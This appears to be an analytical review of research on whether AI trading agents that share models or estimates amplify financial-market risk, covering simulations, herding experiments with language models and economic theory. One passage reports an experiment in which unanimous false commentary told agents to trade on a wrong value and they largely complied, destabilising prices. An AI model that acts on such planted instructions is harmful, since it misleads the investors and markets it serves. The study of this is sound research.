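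In the next experiment, the researchers added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read each round, and ran each set-up with three seeds. The neutral version used generic comments that pointed in different directions. In the false version, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. The agents largely did so. In a market of only AI agents, the tracking error reached five to seven times its level in a market of noise traders.

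| Model | Order size per unit of mispricing | Tracking error, accurate information | Orders in the right direction, neutral commentary | Orders in the right direction, false commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (Flash in the commentary tests) | 1.51 | 1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 100% | 42% |

Agents can score near 50% without guessing. If they pull the price towards a value that is 25% too low, they buy whenever the price falls below that value and sell whenever it rises above it. About half of those orders will happen to push the price towards the true value. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models on general benchmarks, had the lowest score, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

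Volatility rose with the AI share even under neutral commentary. Ross and colleagues describe the effect of AI agents with accurate information as mixed because the agents kept prices closer to the true value on average but made them fluctuate more.

The false-commentary experiment shows that a shared falsehood can make the same agents destabilise a market they would otherwise stabilise. But its design makes that outcome likely. The commentary is unanimous, never stops and contains an explicit instruction. The only other traders act at random, so there is no one who knows the true value and buys when shares are cheap. The experiment also can't show how much the agents' common training contributes, because the falsehood reaches them through their common data.

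Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they simulate a simplified market with one asset, stylised liquidity and a true value that trading cannot affect. Real markets have related assets, traders who adapt and institutional constraints, any of which could make the effects larger or smaller. They leave for future work a test of whether the shared risk persists as the population grows, which is the central prediction of the variance formula. The simulated market also cannot break down, because the market maker never withdraws and losses do not spread between firms. The experiment therefore produces badly wrong prices, but not systemic risk as Ross and colleagues define it.

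### Why agents may give a shared signal too much weight

Besides sharing errors unintentionally, the agents may have a reason to rely on shared information more than its accuracy justifies. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group of people who each want to choose an action close to both an unknown true value and the actions everyone else chooses. John Maynard Keynes compared the second motive to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick.

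Each person sees a private signal and a public one that everybody sees. Write α for the precision of the public signal (one divided by the variance of its error), β for the precision of the private signal, and c for the strength of the wish to match others, between zero and one. In equilibrium, the weight on the public signal is

α/(α + (1 − c)β)

Suppose the two signals are equally precise. Someone who cared only about the true value (c = 0) would weight them equally, at one half each. With c = 0.5, the weight on the public signal rises to 1/1.5, or two thirds. An error in the public signal then moves the average action by two thirds of the error's size instead of half, which raises the variance of the shared error by 78%.

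Everyone in the model is rational. My best guess of the true value is half public signal and half private. My best guess of your guess is three quarters public, because I know the public signal you saw but have to estimate your private one. My guess of your guess of other people's guesses is seven eighths public. The more I care about matching others, the more these guesses about guesses count.

A second gap between what suits each agent and what suits the market arises because averaging over a large group cancels private errors but not the error in a public signal. If 1,000 people each had a private signal and all saw an equally precise public one, they would make their average action most accurate by each putting 99.9% of the weight on the private signal. A person trying to make only their own action accurate would put half the weight on the public signal. Agents who each aim for accuracy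 therefore produce more shared error than the group needs to have, even if none of them wants to conform.

Whether traders want to match each other depends on the circumstances. Someone who buys what everyone else is buying pays a higher price, which is a reason to be different. Morris and Shin also solve the case where people want to differ, and there people give the public signal less weight than its precision warrants. If the public and private signals are equally precise and the wish to differ is as strong as the wish to match was before, the public signal's relative weight falls from 50% to 40%. So overweighting is more plausible for fund managers judged against their peers, or in a panic, than in ordinary trading. It also requires agents to know that others have the signal, so two copies of a model that unknowingly share a bias have no reason to give the biased estimate extra weight.

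Morris and Shin's best-known conclusion is that more precise public information can leave people worse off. Under their formula, this can happen only when c exceeds one half and private signals are more than eight times as precise as public ones. A later reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, instead describes their paper in its subtitle as favouring transparency.

In the laboratory, people respond to the incentive to coordinate roughly as the theory predicts, but less strongly. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, had 108 participants, mostly students in Lyon, play the game in groups of six. When the two signals were equally precise, participants gave the public signal a weight of 66% at c = 0.5, where the theory predicts 67%, and 75% at c = 0.85, where it predicts 87%. They made a larger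 error on a simpler task, in which they only had to estimate the true value. When the public signal was much noisier than the private one and deserved a weight of about 10%, they gave it 36%.

### The advantage of selling first

In a panic, the wish to match others can become very strong. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, connect this old problem to the economics of the AI industry. Building AI systems takes computing power, skilled staff and data, all of which are scarce, and large firms can spread the cost over more customers. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect a few vendors to dominate, which would lead financial institutions to rely on similar analysis of similar data and make booms and busts more extreme.

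Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that AI systems will have learned much about crises. A typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details. Models learn mostly from ordinary times, when past prices are a fair guide to risk. In a crisis, the main danger is what they call endogenous risk, which comes from market participants' reactions to each other. Each institution sells assets or stops lending to protect itself, which puts the others under pressure.

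An example shows why even well-informed agents might run. Suppose an agent holds an asset worth $100 and can sell it immediately for $98. If it waits, the asset is still worth $100 if most others also wait, but the price falls to $80 if most others sell. Waiting is worth $100 minus $20 times the probability of mass selling, so selling is better once that probability exceeds 10%. The agents therefore wait if they all expect the others to wait and sell if they all expect the others to sell, even though the condition of the underlying business is the same in both cases.

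Private information can remove this ambiguity because agents with different evidence are unsure what others will do. Under some conditions, this uncertainty leaves only one possible outcome for each state of the business. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) gives one such condition. If agents have no other prior information, the square root of the private signals' precision must be large enough relative to the precision of the public signal. If the public signal becomes twice as precise, the private signals must become four times as precise to compensate. A precise forecast that every agent receives from the same vendor could therefore make a run possible where none was before.

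If the market price reveals what agents know, its precision as a public signal rises with the square of their private precision. Past some point, improving every agent's private research strengthens this shared signal so much that both outcomes become possible again. This could happen even if every agent used a different model.

Speed makes a run harder to stop. Human institutions might take days or weeks to decide to sell, which gives central banks time to lend and bargain hunters time to raise money. AI agents could make the same decisions in minutes. If the price falls before buyers can respond, it will fall further, which may make selling the better choice for more agents.

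The example derives the two possible outcomes from the assumption that selling early pays, but it does not determine which one will occur. A reliable shared forecast could equally convince every agent that the others will wait. Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that AI will make bad outcomes more likely is a judgement about how institutions will use AI, and they do not give a probability for those outcomes.

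### When a low price damages the business itself

The simulation by Ross and colleagues holds the true value fixed whatever happens to the price. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, drop this assumption. In their model, a price that is too low makes the business itself worth less, for instance because lenders charge it more or its collateral loses value. AI systems retrained on the new prices then become more pessimistic and sell again. Meng and Chen summarise the process in two formulas:

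coupling = (AI share × ρ × feedback)/price impact

multiplier = 1/(1 − coupling)

The AI share is the fraction of institutions that use AI, and feedback is the fraction of a pricing error that passes into the true value. The weight of common noise in the AI systems' signals is ρ. If common and individual noise are equally variable, the correlation between two systems' errors is ρ², so a ρ of 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.36. The multiplier measures how much larger the worst losses become and has the same form as the one for loop gain.

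If feedback is zero, the coupling is zero and the multiplier is one, so correlated signals still add volatility but nothing amplifies it. Meng and Chen present this as a formal result, although it follows directly from their definition of the coupling. In their model, agreement among agents is therefore not enough to create systemic risk, which is an important concession from the side that fears shared estimates.

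Meng and Chen also conclude that the danger accelerates as more institutions adopt AI. Their formula for the coupling has price impact in the denominator, and price impact falls as AI trading grows. They describe this fall as a loss of market depth, but they define price impact as the inverse of depth, so a lower price impact means a deeper market. A deeper market weakens a spiral of selling in the loop gain calculation but strengthens the coupling in their formula. They do not resolve this contradiction, so their claim of accelerating danger is hard to accept.

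Meng and Chen's estimate of the multiplier is uncertain for other reasons too. They put the AI share at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and feedback at 0.28, and arrive at a coupling between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make worst-case losses 18–54% larger than without AI. They infer the feedback figure from how slowly gaps close between share prices and values based on analysts' forecasts, but acknowledge that such gaps could also last because investors take time to learn.

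Meng and Chen support the model with data on the holdings that large US investment managers report every quarter. On a scale from zero (no overlap) to one (identical portfolios), average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the years to 2022. The rise is statistically significant but small, and index investing or the growth of a few giant companies could produce the same pattern. They check for both and call their causal evidence suggestive.

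A sharper test compares the spread of firms' returns in calm and turbulent quarters. Among firms that disclose using AI, the spread was about the same in both (a ratio of 1.08), while among other firms it was 1.41 times as large in turbulent quarters. If forced sales were the main problem, firms would sell at different speeds in a crisis and their returns would spread out. The result fits the idea that AI users make the same errors in calm and turbulent periods, but the data include few crises and cannot show what happened within a quarter.

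Meng and Chen also argue that reliance on AI would be hard to undo, because people lose skills they stop using. In their simulation of 500 institutions, the move to AI takes about 8 years and the return to human judgement takes more than 15. They assume that human skill fades with disuse, at a rate taken from research on memory and training, and the slow return follows from that assumption.

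## The case that shared estimates mostly steady prices

If agents all value a share at $104, they will buy it at $100, sell it at $108 and do nothing at $104. Economists who worry less about shared estimates argue that competition between such traders moves the price to the common estimate, after which none of them has a reason to trade. Experimental evidence also suggests that language models are less inclined than people to follow a crowd.

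### Competing away a shared estimate

Suppose N traders all estimate that a share is underpriced by m. Each share they buy raises the price by λ, and everyone pays the final price. A trader who buys x shares while the others buy X in total expects a profit of

x × (m − λ(x + X))

This is largest when x = (m − λX)/(2λ). If each trader knows that the other N − 1 are doing the same calculation, then X = (N − 1)x, which gives x = m/(λ(N + 1)). Together they raise the price by

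N/(N + 1) × m

If each trader believes that nobody else has the estimate, then each sets X to zero and buys m/(2λ). Together they raise the price by

N/2 × m

| Number of traders | Price move if each allows for the others | Price move if each thinks itself alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50m | 0.5m |
| 2 | 0.67m | 1m |
| 10 | 0.91m | 5m |
| 100 | 0.99m | 50m |

Suppose ten traders value a $100 share at $104, in a market where buying a million shares raises the price by $1. If each accounts for the others' trades, each buys about 364,000 shares and the price rises to $103.64. If each assumes it is the only one trading, each buys 2 million shares, expecting to pay $102 and make $4 million. The price instead rises to $120, and each loses $32 million even though the estimate was right. If they then repeated the mistake, they would see the share as overpriced by $16, and their sales would push the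 price down to $40.

Suppose the estimate is wrong and the share is really worth $100. The traders who allow for each other push the price $3.64 too high, and the others push it $20 too high. Competition within the first group does not multiply the shared error, and the price error stays below $4 however many traders join. This is the main argument that agreement is harmless. It is not entirely harmless, though, because one trader acting alone on the same error would have moved the price by only $2. Competing traders pass nearly all of a shared error into the price, and only traders with a different estimate can correct it.

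Competition also makes prices react faster. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, a single informed trader trades gradually to avoid revealing what they know. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) replaces this trader with several who have the same private information and can trade in a series of auctions. Waiting is no longer profitable, because the others will have moved the price in the meantime. The traders therefore compete aggressively, and the price very quickly reflects most of their information. As the time between auctions shrinks to zero, the price reflects all of their information immediately, and the market becomes infinitely deep, meaning that further orders don't move the price at all.

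The one-period example shows roughly how fast the gap closes. If traders repeat their calculation each round without looking ahead, a single trader leaves half of the gap after one round and a quarter after two. With ten traders, 9% remains after one round and less than 1% after two.

This is useful if the shared information is true, as it is in Holden and Subrahmanyam's model. AI agents that all read a company's accounts correctly would correct its share price within moments. A shared misreading would presumably affect the price just as fast, leaving investors with better evidence less time to respond.

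### Whether traders know how many others agree

The difference between $103.64 and $120 comes entirely from what the traders believe about each other. In practice, they will know only roughly how many competitors they have. If N traders each believe that there are n of them, the price moves by N/(n + 1) times m. A thousand agents that guess 900 overshoot by about 11%, and a thousand that guess 500 move the price about twice as far as they should. Copies of one model may well make the same guess, in which case their mistakes about n would not average out either.

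In his *Presidential Address* to the American Finance Association, Stein (2009) argued that professional investors often can't know how many of their peers are entering the same trade. In one of his examples, from 2001–2002, the index provider MSCI changed the weights of shares in its indices. Arbitrageurs knew that index funds would have to buy the shares whose weights were going up, so they bought those shares first. Too many of them did this, prices overreacted, and the trade did not make the money they expected.

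Stein limits the argument to what he calls "unanchored" strategies, in which traders have no independent estimate of value they can use to decide when to stop. In the example above, a trader who refuses to pay more than $104 doesn't need to know how many others there are. If all ten set that limit, their buying stops at $104 even if each thinks itself alone. An AI agent that values a company from its accounts can set such a limit more easily than one that estimates drift from past prices, because a rise in the price also raises the drift estimate. The reassuring result therefore applies better to agents that estimate value than to the filtering agents in the loop gain calculation.

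*Trading in Crowded Markets* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2025) models traders who misjudge how many others are well informed. Each trader has a target holding and moves only part of the way towards it, since trading faster would cost more. Traders who think the market is crowded choose smaller targets and approach them more slowly. With 40 traders and the paper's default settings, the formula implies that a trader closes 93% of the gap to its target if it believes 18% of the others are well informed, and 49% if it believes 70% are. Traders who underestimate the crowd take positions that are too large and earn less than they expected, because the price already contains more of their information than they realise. According to the paper, traders may need a long time to notice this mistake from their profits, and even small misjudgements can lead to large price falls when someone has to sell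 quickly.

In the same model, shared estimates can make a market more liquid, depending on why traders' signals are alike. If the signals share more true information, traders are warier of each other and the market is thinner, but if they share more noise, the market is deeper. Each trader infers the average of the others' signals from the price and trades on the difference between that average and its own signal. Noise that everyone shares cancels out of this difference, so traders are more willing to take the other side of each other's orders. The shared noise still affects the price, which depends on the average signal, so a market that looks unusually liquid could have a shared error in its price.

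Some evidence suggests that professional investors take each other's trading into account. Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke (2020), in *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns*, study momentum trading, which means buying shares that have recently risen and selling those that have fallen. Momentum is a good test because it is unanchored. In their model, crowding creates a risk of extreme losses only if traders ignore their effect on each other. In data on institutional holdings, more crowding generally went with lower expected crash risk. This fits the idea that investors adjust for each other, but the same pattern would appear if investors crowded into momentum when they could see that a crash was unlikely.

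Correlated trading by machines also has a fairly benign record in currency markets. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) found that the strategies of algorithmic traders were highly correlated but that this did not seem to make the market work worse, "at least not on average". The evidence is unusually direct because their data, described in a 2009 version of the paper, cover most of the trading between dealers in three major currency pairs in 2006 and 2007 and separate computer trades from human ones minute by minute. But a two-year average can hide the few very bad hours that matter for systemic risk.

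Traders have a reason to find out how many others are making the same trade if not knowing loses them money. Kondor and Zawadowski (2020) model investors who are unsure how many competitors have already entered a new market and can gather information about this before deciding whether to enter. In their model, more competition still does not improve how capital is allocated. AI agents might gather such information cheaply, but a trading firm has little reason to tell its rivals which model it uses or how much money it trades with that model.

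### One signal and many time horizons

Traders who share a signal may still act on it over different periods. A market maker cares about the next few seconds and a fund about the next few months. In *Mean-field equilibrium of heterogeneous agents under market impact*, Leclère and Rosenbaum (2026) ask whether trading by such a population can remove a shared signal from the price altogether.

The price in their model is made up of an unpredictable random movement, a common signal, and the price impact of the agents' own positions. All the agents can see the common signal, and they expect shocks to it to fade. Each agent forecasts how the price will change over its own horizon and takes a position equal to the forecast. The forecast includes a fraction α of the expected change in everyone's price impact, from none of it at α = 0 to all of it at α = 1.

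Suppose a shock to the signal adds $1 to the price. The agents expect this to fade, so they sell, and their selling removes some of the $1 straight away. If G is the immediate impact of one unit of position, the share of the shock that still reaches the price directly is

(1 − (1 − α)G)/(1 + αG)

This is zero when G(1 − α) = 1. Agents that account for half of their collective impact (α = 0.5) therefore cancel the direct effect if G is 2. If G is 0.5, they sell too little, and 60 cents of a $1 rise remains. If G is 4, they sell too much and turn the $1 rise into a direct fall of 33 cents. At the same G, agents that ignored each other completely would turn it into a fall of $3. As in the competition example, trading on a shared signal steadies the price when agents allow for each other but can destabilise it when they don't.

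Even at the exact balance, the signal affects the price indirectly, through past trades and the mix of horizons. Leclère and Rosenbaum prove that the whole effect disappears only in a limit where the agents come close to accounting for all of the collective impact and G grows so that the balance still holds. Some of the impact must also be permanent, and the influence of old shocks on the agents' positions must fade quickly enough. The price then contains only the unpredictable part. Separately, if the signal is very jagged and too many agents have extremely short horizons, some of the jaggedness remains in the price at the balance.

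Nothing in the model pushes α and G towards this balance, so it is hard to say how close real markets are to it. Leclère and Rosenbaum link the balance to a common type of model of how orders arrive, in which each order triggers further orders. They show that, if the two models' impact curves have the same shape, the balance holds when the average number of orders that one order directly triggers equals α. Researchers often study markets in which that number is close to one. This is suggestive, but the two models measure impact in different units, and the comparison does not show that traders anticipate each other as well as the result requires.

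The model also has less comforting solutions. In one example, where all the agents have the same horizon and price impact is permanent, agents can hold positions without a signal, only because each expects the others' trades to move the price. With α = 0.5 and G = 2, which satisfies the balance exactly, these positions double over every horizon. Leclère and Rosenbaum rule out such cases by considering only solutions in which the effect of a shock dies away. That is a reasonable way to get a unique solution, but the growing positions look a lot like a bubble, so the assumption excludes one of the outcomes people worry about.

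Most importantly, the signal in this model is a real part of the price. The agents are right that the $1 rise will fade, and their selling offsets it. If they all saw a $1 rise that wasn't there, the same selling would, in the limit, leave the price $1 too low. The pricing error is again about as large as the shared error.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, tested whether AI agents are prone to herding, which in economics means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. Their paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), repeats an experiment on 32 finance professionals in London that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, with four language models in place of the professionals: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. All four are now well behind the best models.

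In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Eight traders act one after another, and each can see what earlier traders did. Each also gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, the trader decides what to do for each colour. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the signal, and one who would buy on both is ignoring it. After each trade, a market maker updates the price using Bayes' theorem.

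The experiment has two main versions. In one, the market maker knows that every trader is informed, so the price fully reflects past trades and following the private signal is always best. In the other, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed, so the price moves too slowly. After several purchases, a trader can then profit by buying even on a blue signal.

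| Decision | People, full price updating | AI, full price updating | People, slow updating | AI, slow updating | AI told when herding pays, slow updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed one colour, did not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Ignored the signal and traded with the crowd | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 47% |
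| Ignored the signal and traded against the crowd | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 7% |
| Other | 21% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 5% |

The AI figures are averages over the four models. Hansen and Lee estimated the split of human decisions into trading with and against the crowd, because the original results did not include it.

The models never herded in either main version of the experiment, even though herding was the more profitable choice in 37% of their decisions when the price moved slowly. Hansen and Lee (2026) also used the decision rates from the experiment to simulate longer markets of 100 trades. Prices reached the true value faster with AI traders than with human ones, and a market of half AI and half people did almost as well as an all-AI market. They also cite Henning and colleagues, who found that AI agents priced assets close to their fundamental value, and Muntoni, who found that AI agents'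 forecasts produced steadier prices than people's did. Muntoni's result depended on the wording of the instructions and on how much randomness the models' settings allowed.

The models' explanations show that they did not herd because they mostly left the earlier trades out of their calculations, rather than considering them and rejecting them. In one round, the earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a blue signal meant a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. Someone who also used the trading record would have valued it at 83 and bought.

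This complicates the wider case, because the models avoided herding by largely ignoring other traders, while the competition argument works only if traders take each other into account. An agent that values an asset from its own signal alone may also decide how much to buy as if no one else were trading. The experiment could not test this, because each trader could buy or sell only one unit.

Hansen and Lee guided the models towards the most profitable choice by specifying in the prompt when herding was optimal (last column of the table). The share of herding decisions rose from zero to 47%, and the average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A general instruction to act as a professional trader who maximises profit had little effect. A trading firm could not give its agents such exact advice, but it could train them on their profits, which might teach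 them to herd.

In the simulations, the guided agents were usually better than the others at finding the right price, but occasionally far worse. Their median pricing error fell to zero faster than that of people or ordinary AI agents. After 100 trades, three quarters of the runs had an error of 0.13 or less, but the worst run had an error of 99.99, almost the largest possible. In that run, a few early traders had received wrong signals and everyone after them followed. Rare errors of this size could well be worse for financial stability than constant small ones.

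### Shared errors without herding

Agents can make the same mistake without imitating each other. In the experiment, each trader's signal has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, so the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000. If one AI system interpreted the news for all eight traders, they would all be wrong 30% of the time. They could then all sell an asset worth 100 without herding, because each would be following its own signal.

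Hansen and Lee mention the concern that widespread use of the same models will make trading more correlated, but say that it is "not the focus of our work". In the 2026 version, they add that if traders use AI to decide whether news is good or bad, their signals may become more alike and markets more correlated. Many firms would probably use AI this way, since language models are best at reading large amounts of text.

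One of their own tests produced a shared error of this kind. They changed the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. Its copies made this mistake from the first round, so they could not have picked it up from each other. Nova Pro mostly kept following its signals, and Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. A market that used only Claude 3.5 would have traded in the wrong direction without any herding, while one that used several models would have had some traders on the other side. How much a mix of models protects a market in practice depends on how much forecasts differ between models and between runs of the same model.

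## The case that common selling rules are the danger

A selling rule can make an agent sell shares that it estimates are underpriced. In the earlier worked example, an investor who revised the estimated drift after a 10% fall sold shares worth 2.6% of their wealth. If a client has 60% of their wealth in shares and crosses a loss limit that halves the holding, they sell shares worth about 30% of their wealth, regardless of their agent's estimate of the market. Agents that follow such rules could therefore crash a market even if their estimates of its prospects differ, while agents without the rules could have very similar estimates and do little harm.

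The main evidence for this view is a simulation that Kohli, an independent researcher, published in October 2026.

### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

The simulated agents manage money for 3,000 clients, who hold cash and shares in 20 large American companies. Kohli generates the returns that the shares would have had without the agents by joining blocks of real daily returns from 1990–2022 in random order, with an average block length of 20 days. This keeps some features of real markets, such as the tendency of shares to fall together in a crisis.

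Each agent runs on a model from one of a few providers. In the main runs, the providers' market shares match those of consumer chatbots, so about 80% of the agents use the same model. An agent's opinion of a stock has a part common to all agents (29% of the variance), a part common to users of the same provider (31%) and a part specific to the client (40%). The 40% is an assumption, and the split of the rest follows Ross and colleagues' estimate of the shared floor. Agents also expect recent returns to continue to some extent.

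The agent uses these opinions to make small changes to the client's long-run plan, which puts between 30% and 90% of their wealth in shares. It updates them only when the client talks to it. The chance of a conversation is about 10% on a quiet day and 40% after a price move of two standard deviations.

The selling rules apply every day, whether or not there is a conversation. Half of the agents have the volatility limit described earlier, and 30% have the 15% loss limit. Agents with the loss limit buy back once the loss shrinks to 7.5%.

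The agents' effect on a share's price is

daily volatility × √(outstanding net orders/one day's trading volume)

If daily volatility is 2% and the agents' outstanding sales equal a quarter of a day's trading volume, the price is 1% lower than it would otherwise be. About 5% of those sales drop out of the calculation each day as new buyers arrive.

Kohli measures how far the agents' trades move the index over each five-day period and reports the fall that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. This tail loss is zero without agents, however turbulent the market, so it measures only the agents' effect.

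### More agents, or more similar agents

At today's chatbot market shares, the average correlation between two agents' views in the model is 0.49. By the formula for the effective number of agents, the population is equivalent to about two independent investors. Splitting the market equally among an unlimited number of providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because the agents' views would still share the part common to all AI models.

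In the simulation, tail losses rose with the amount of money the agents managed. The tail loss was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Fifteen times as much money caused about three and a half times the loss, roughly as the square-root law predicts. Tail losses stayed about the same, or fell slightly, when the market moved from independent models to a single provider. If similar views caused market-wide selling, that change should have increased the losses.

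Kohli also gave the same views and selling rules to a traditional robo-adviser, an automated service that reviews each client once every 21 trading days and does nothing in between. The reviews fall on different days for different clients. The AI agents' tail losses were 1.47–1.90 times as large as the robo-adviser's. At a 5% market share, the ratio was 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79, so the true difference could be very small. The comparison is better evidence about speed and timing than about selling rules alone, because the AI agents check their limits daily, trade immediately and hear from more clients after a large price move.

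Many of the results come from only three or four runs of each market, and they vary a lot. The tail loss in the baseline market is 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little.

Kohli then replayed seven real sell-offs with agents holding 10% of the market.

| Episode | Largest fall without agents | Change in the fall with agents (percentage points) |
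|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | +2.5 ± 0.6 |
| 2000–01 dot-com crash | 26.3% | +1.1 ± 0.8 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.5 ± 0.3 |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | +1.8 ± 0.4 |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | +0.9 ± 1.5 |
| 2020 pandemic | 39.7% | +8.6 ± 1.1 |
| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | −0.2 ± 1.0 |

In 2020, the agents added 8.58 percentage points to the market's fall, deepening it from 40% to about 48%. In 2008, they made the final low slightly less severe. The 2008 decline was slow enough for agents to sell early and start buying back before the market reached its low, but in 2020 they were all selling as prices dropped.

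The 2020 figure may be too high. Funds that cut their holdings when volatility rises already existed in 2020, so the actual price history includes the effect of their sales. The replay treats that history as the fall that would have happened without automatic selling, then adds more selling of the same kind.

### Moving money between shares and out of shares

Most of the agents' opinions in Kohli's model are about one share relative to another. An agent that prefers a chip maker to a bank sells shares in the bank and buys shares in the chip maker. If thousands of agents agree, the two prices move apart but the index barely changes. A selling rule instead makes the agent sell both and hold cash.

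When Kohli let agents act more strongly on their opinions, the largest movements of single shares relative to the index rose from 3.27% to 4.45%. The index's tail loss hardly changed, from 1.95% to 1.86%. Shared views therefore caused crowding in individual shares rather than in the index as a whole.

The simulation's most surprising result is that similar views sometimes reduced the tail loss. Among agents with strong opinions, the loss was 2.05% when the models were independent and 1.44% when everyone used one provider. The square-root law explains how this can happen. Suppose there are two shares, and outstanding net sales of F units lower a share's price by √F, while net purchases raise it by the same amount. If the agents sell one unit of each share in a market with no other orders, both prices fall by 1. But if they had already moved four units from share B to share A, A would be up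 by 2 and B down by 2. Selling one unit of each would then take A from 2 to √3, or 1.73, and B from −2 to −√5, or −2.24, an average fall of 0.25 instead of 1.

It would be unwise to rely on this protection, because it depends on the square-root curve being steepest when there are no outstanding orders. If impact were proportional to order size, the index would fall by 1 in both cases. When Kohli made impact proportional, the benefit of similar views shrank to less than its margin of error. Similar views did not increase market-wide selling under either impact law.

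### What the remedies reveal about the cause

Kohli tested several ways of making the agents less alike, using the same clients, views and underlying returns with and without each change.

| Change | Effect on the tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 |
| Client-specific part of views raised from 40% to 80% | +6% ± 3 |
| Random noise added to views, at twice their usual spread | +12% ± 4 |
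| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 |
| Selling rules that differ between agents | −52% ± 6 |
| Cap on the agents' daily trading after heavy flows | −35% ± 4 |
| Slower trades, different rules and the cap together | −63% ± 4 |

Adding noise made the outcome worse because the agents kept reversing their trades. They replaced their whole portfolio about 11 times a year instead of once, and the trading costs reduced the clients' welfare by the equivalent of 2.3% of wealth a year.

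Giving the agents different selling rules halved the tail loss without changing their opinions or trading speed. The 63% reduction is weaker evidence that selling rules were the cause, because slower trading and a cap restrain every trade, including those that come from opinions. Kohli also tried the opposite change, giving every agent selling rules, and the tail loss rose from about 1.9% to 2.8%.

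The best remedy depended on which selling rule the agents shared. When all agents limited volatility and none had a loss limit, varying the limits cut the tail loss by 65%, while spreading trades over five days cut it by only 19%. When all agents had the loss limit instead, slower trading cut it by 34%, and varying the limits made no clear difference.

This is the reverse of what Kohli's simplified theory suggested, but it makes sense in hindsight. All agents see volatility rise at the same time, mostly because of events in the underlying market, and selling slowly does not change that signal. Different limits make them respond at different times. Loss limits already take effect at different times because clients hold different proportions of their wealth in shares. A client with 90% in shares loses 15% of their wealth when the market falls by 17%, while one with 30% in shares loses that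 much only when it falls by 50%.

The combined remedy reduced the tail loss by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, including different price impact, market turnover and numbers of agents. Kohli's main estimate of its effect on clients is a small gain, but the estimates under the alternative assumptions ranged from a loss to a gain, and none of these was statistically distinguishable from zero.

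Nagaraj and Lee, whose conclusion about shared models Kohli disputes, also accept that using different models is not enough if agents react to each other. They argue that preventing this amplification requires separating the environments in which agents interact, which they acknowledge is hard when a disturbance affects the whole market.

### A warning index

A supervisor cannot observe every agent's opinions and selling rules. Kohli therefore proposes an index that needs only public prices, an estimate of price impact and the agents' total trades:

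fragility = impact × volatility × √(variability of net trades)/(1 − loop gain)

The index measures variability as the standard deviation of the agents' daily net trades relative to normal market volume. It estimates the loop gain by multiplying the response of prices to the agents' trades by the response of those trades to the previous day's return.

Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated five-year markets with randomly chosen settings. The test was whether the index, calculated from the first half of each run, could predict the tail loss in the second half. Kohli fitted the relationship on 160 markets and tested it on the other 80. In the test markets, the index explained 56% of the variation in tail losses. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, the correlation between their views 12%, and the concentration of providers none. The index's typical error was 0.39 percentage points,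 which is large compared with the median tail loss of 0.87%.

The test gives the index an advantage because the index's formula uses the same square-root law that determines prices in the simulation. A real market might follow a different law. The loop gain did not improve the forecasts, so the test supports watching the size of the agents' trades more than it supports any theory of how selling causes more selling.

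The average correlation between agents' trades explained only 1% of the variation, which seems odd if simultaneous selling is the danger. One possible reason is that the average covers two and a half years of mostly quiet days, when the selling rules do nothing. Agents could trade quite differently on those days and still sell together on the few days that matter, and a supervisor who tracked average similarity would miss the joint selling.

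### A shared error about the whole market

The strongest objection to Kohli's conclusion is that shared views have little opportunity to move the index in the simulation. If an agent's opinions on 20 shares are independent, the optimistic and pessimistic ones largely cancel, and their average varies only 22% (1/√20) as much as the opinion on a single share. In the ordinary runs, agents have no separate view of the market as a whole, except that they tend to expect recent returns to continue.

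The agents also act cautiously on their estimates. In the baseline, their bets make a portfolio's return differ from that of the long-run plan by about 0.8% a year. Even if that difference came entirely from a single bet on the market's direction, the bet would change an agent's shareholding by only about 4% of the client's wealth, while a loss limit can change it by 30%. Under the simple position rule, by contrast, an ordinary error in the drift estimate moved a third of an investor's wealth. The finding that rules move more money than estimates do is therefore partly a result of the model's assumptions.

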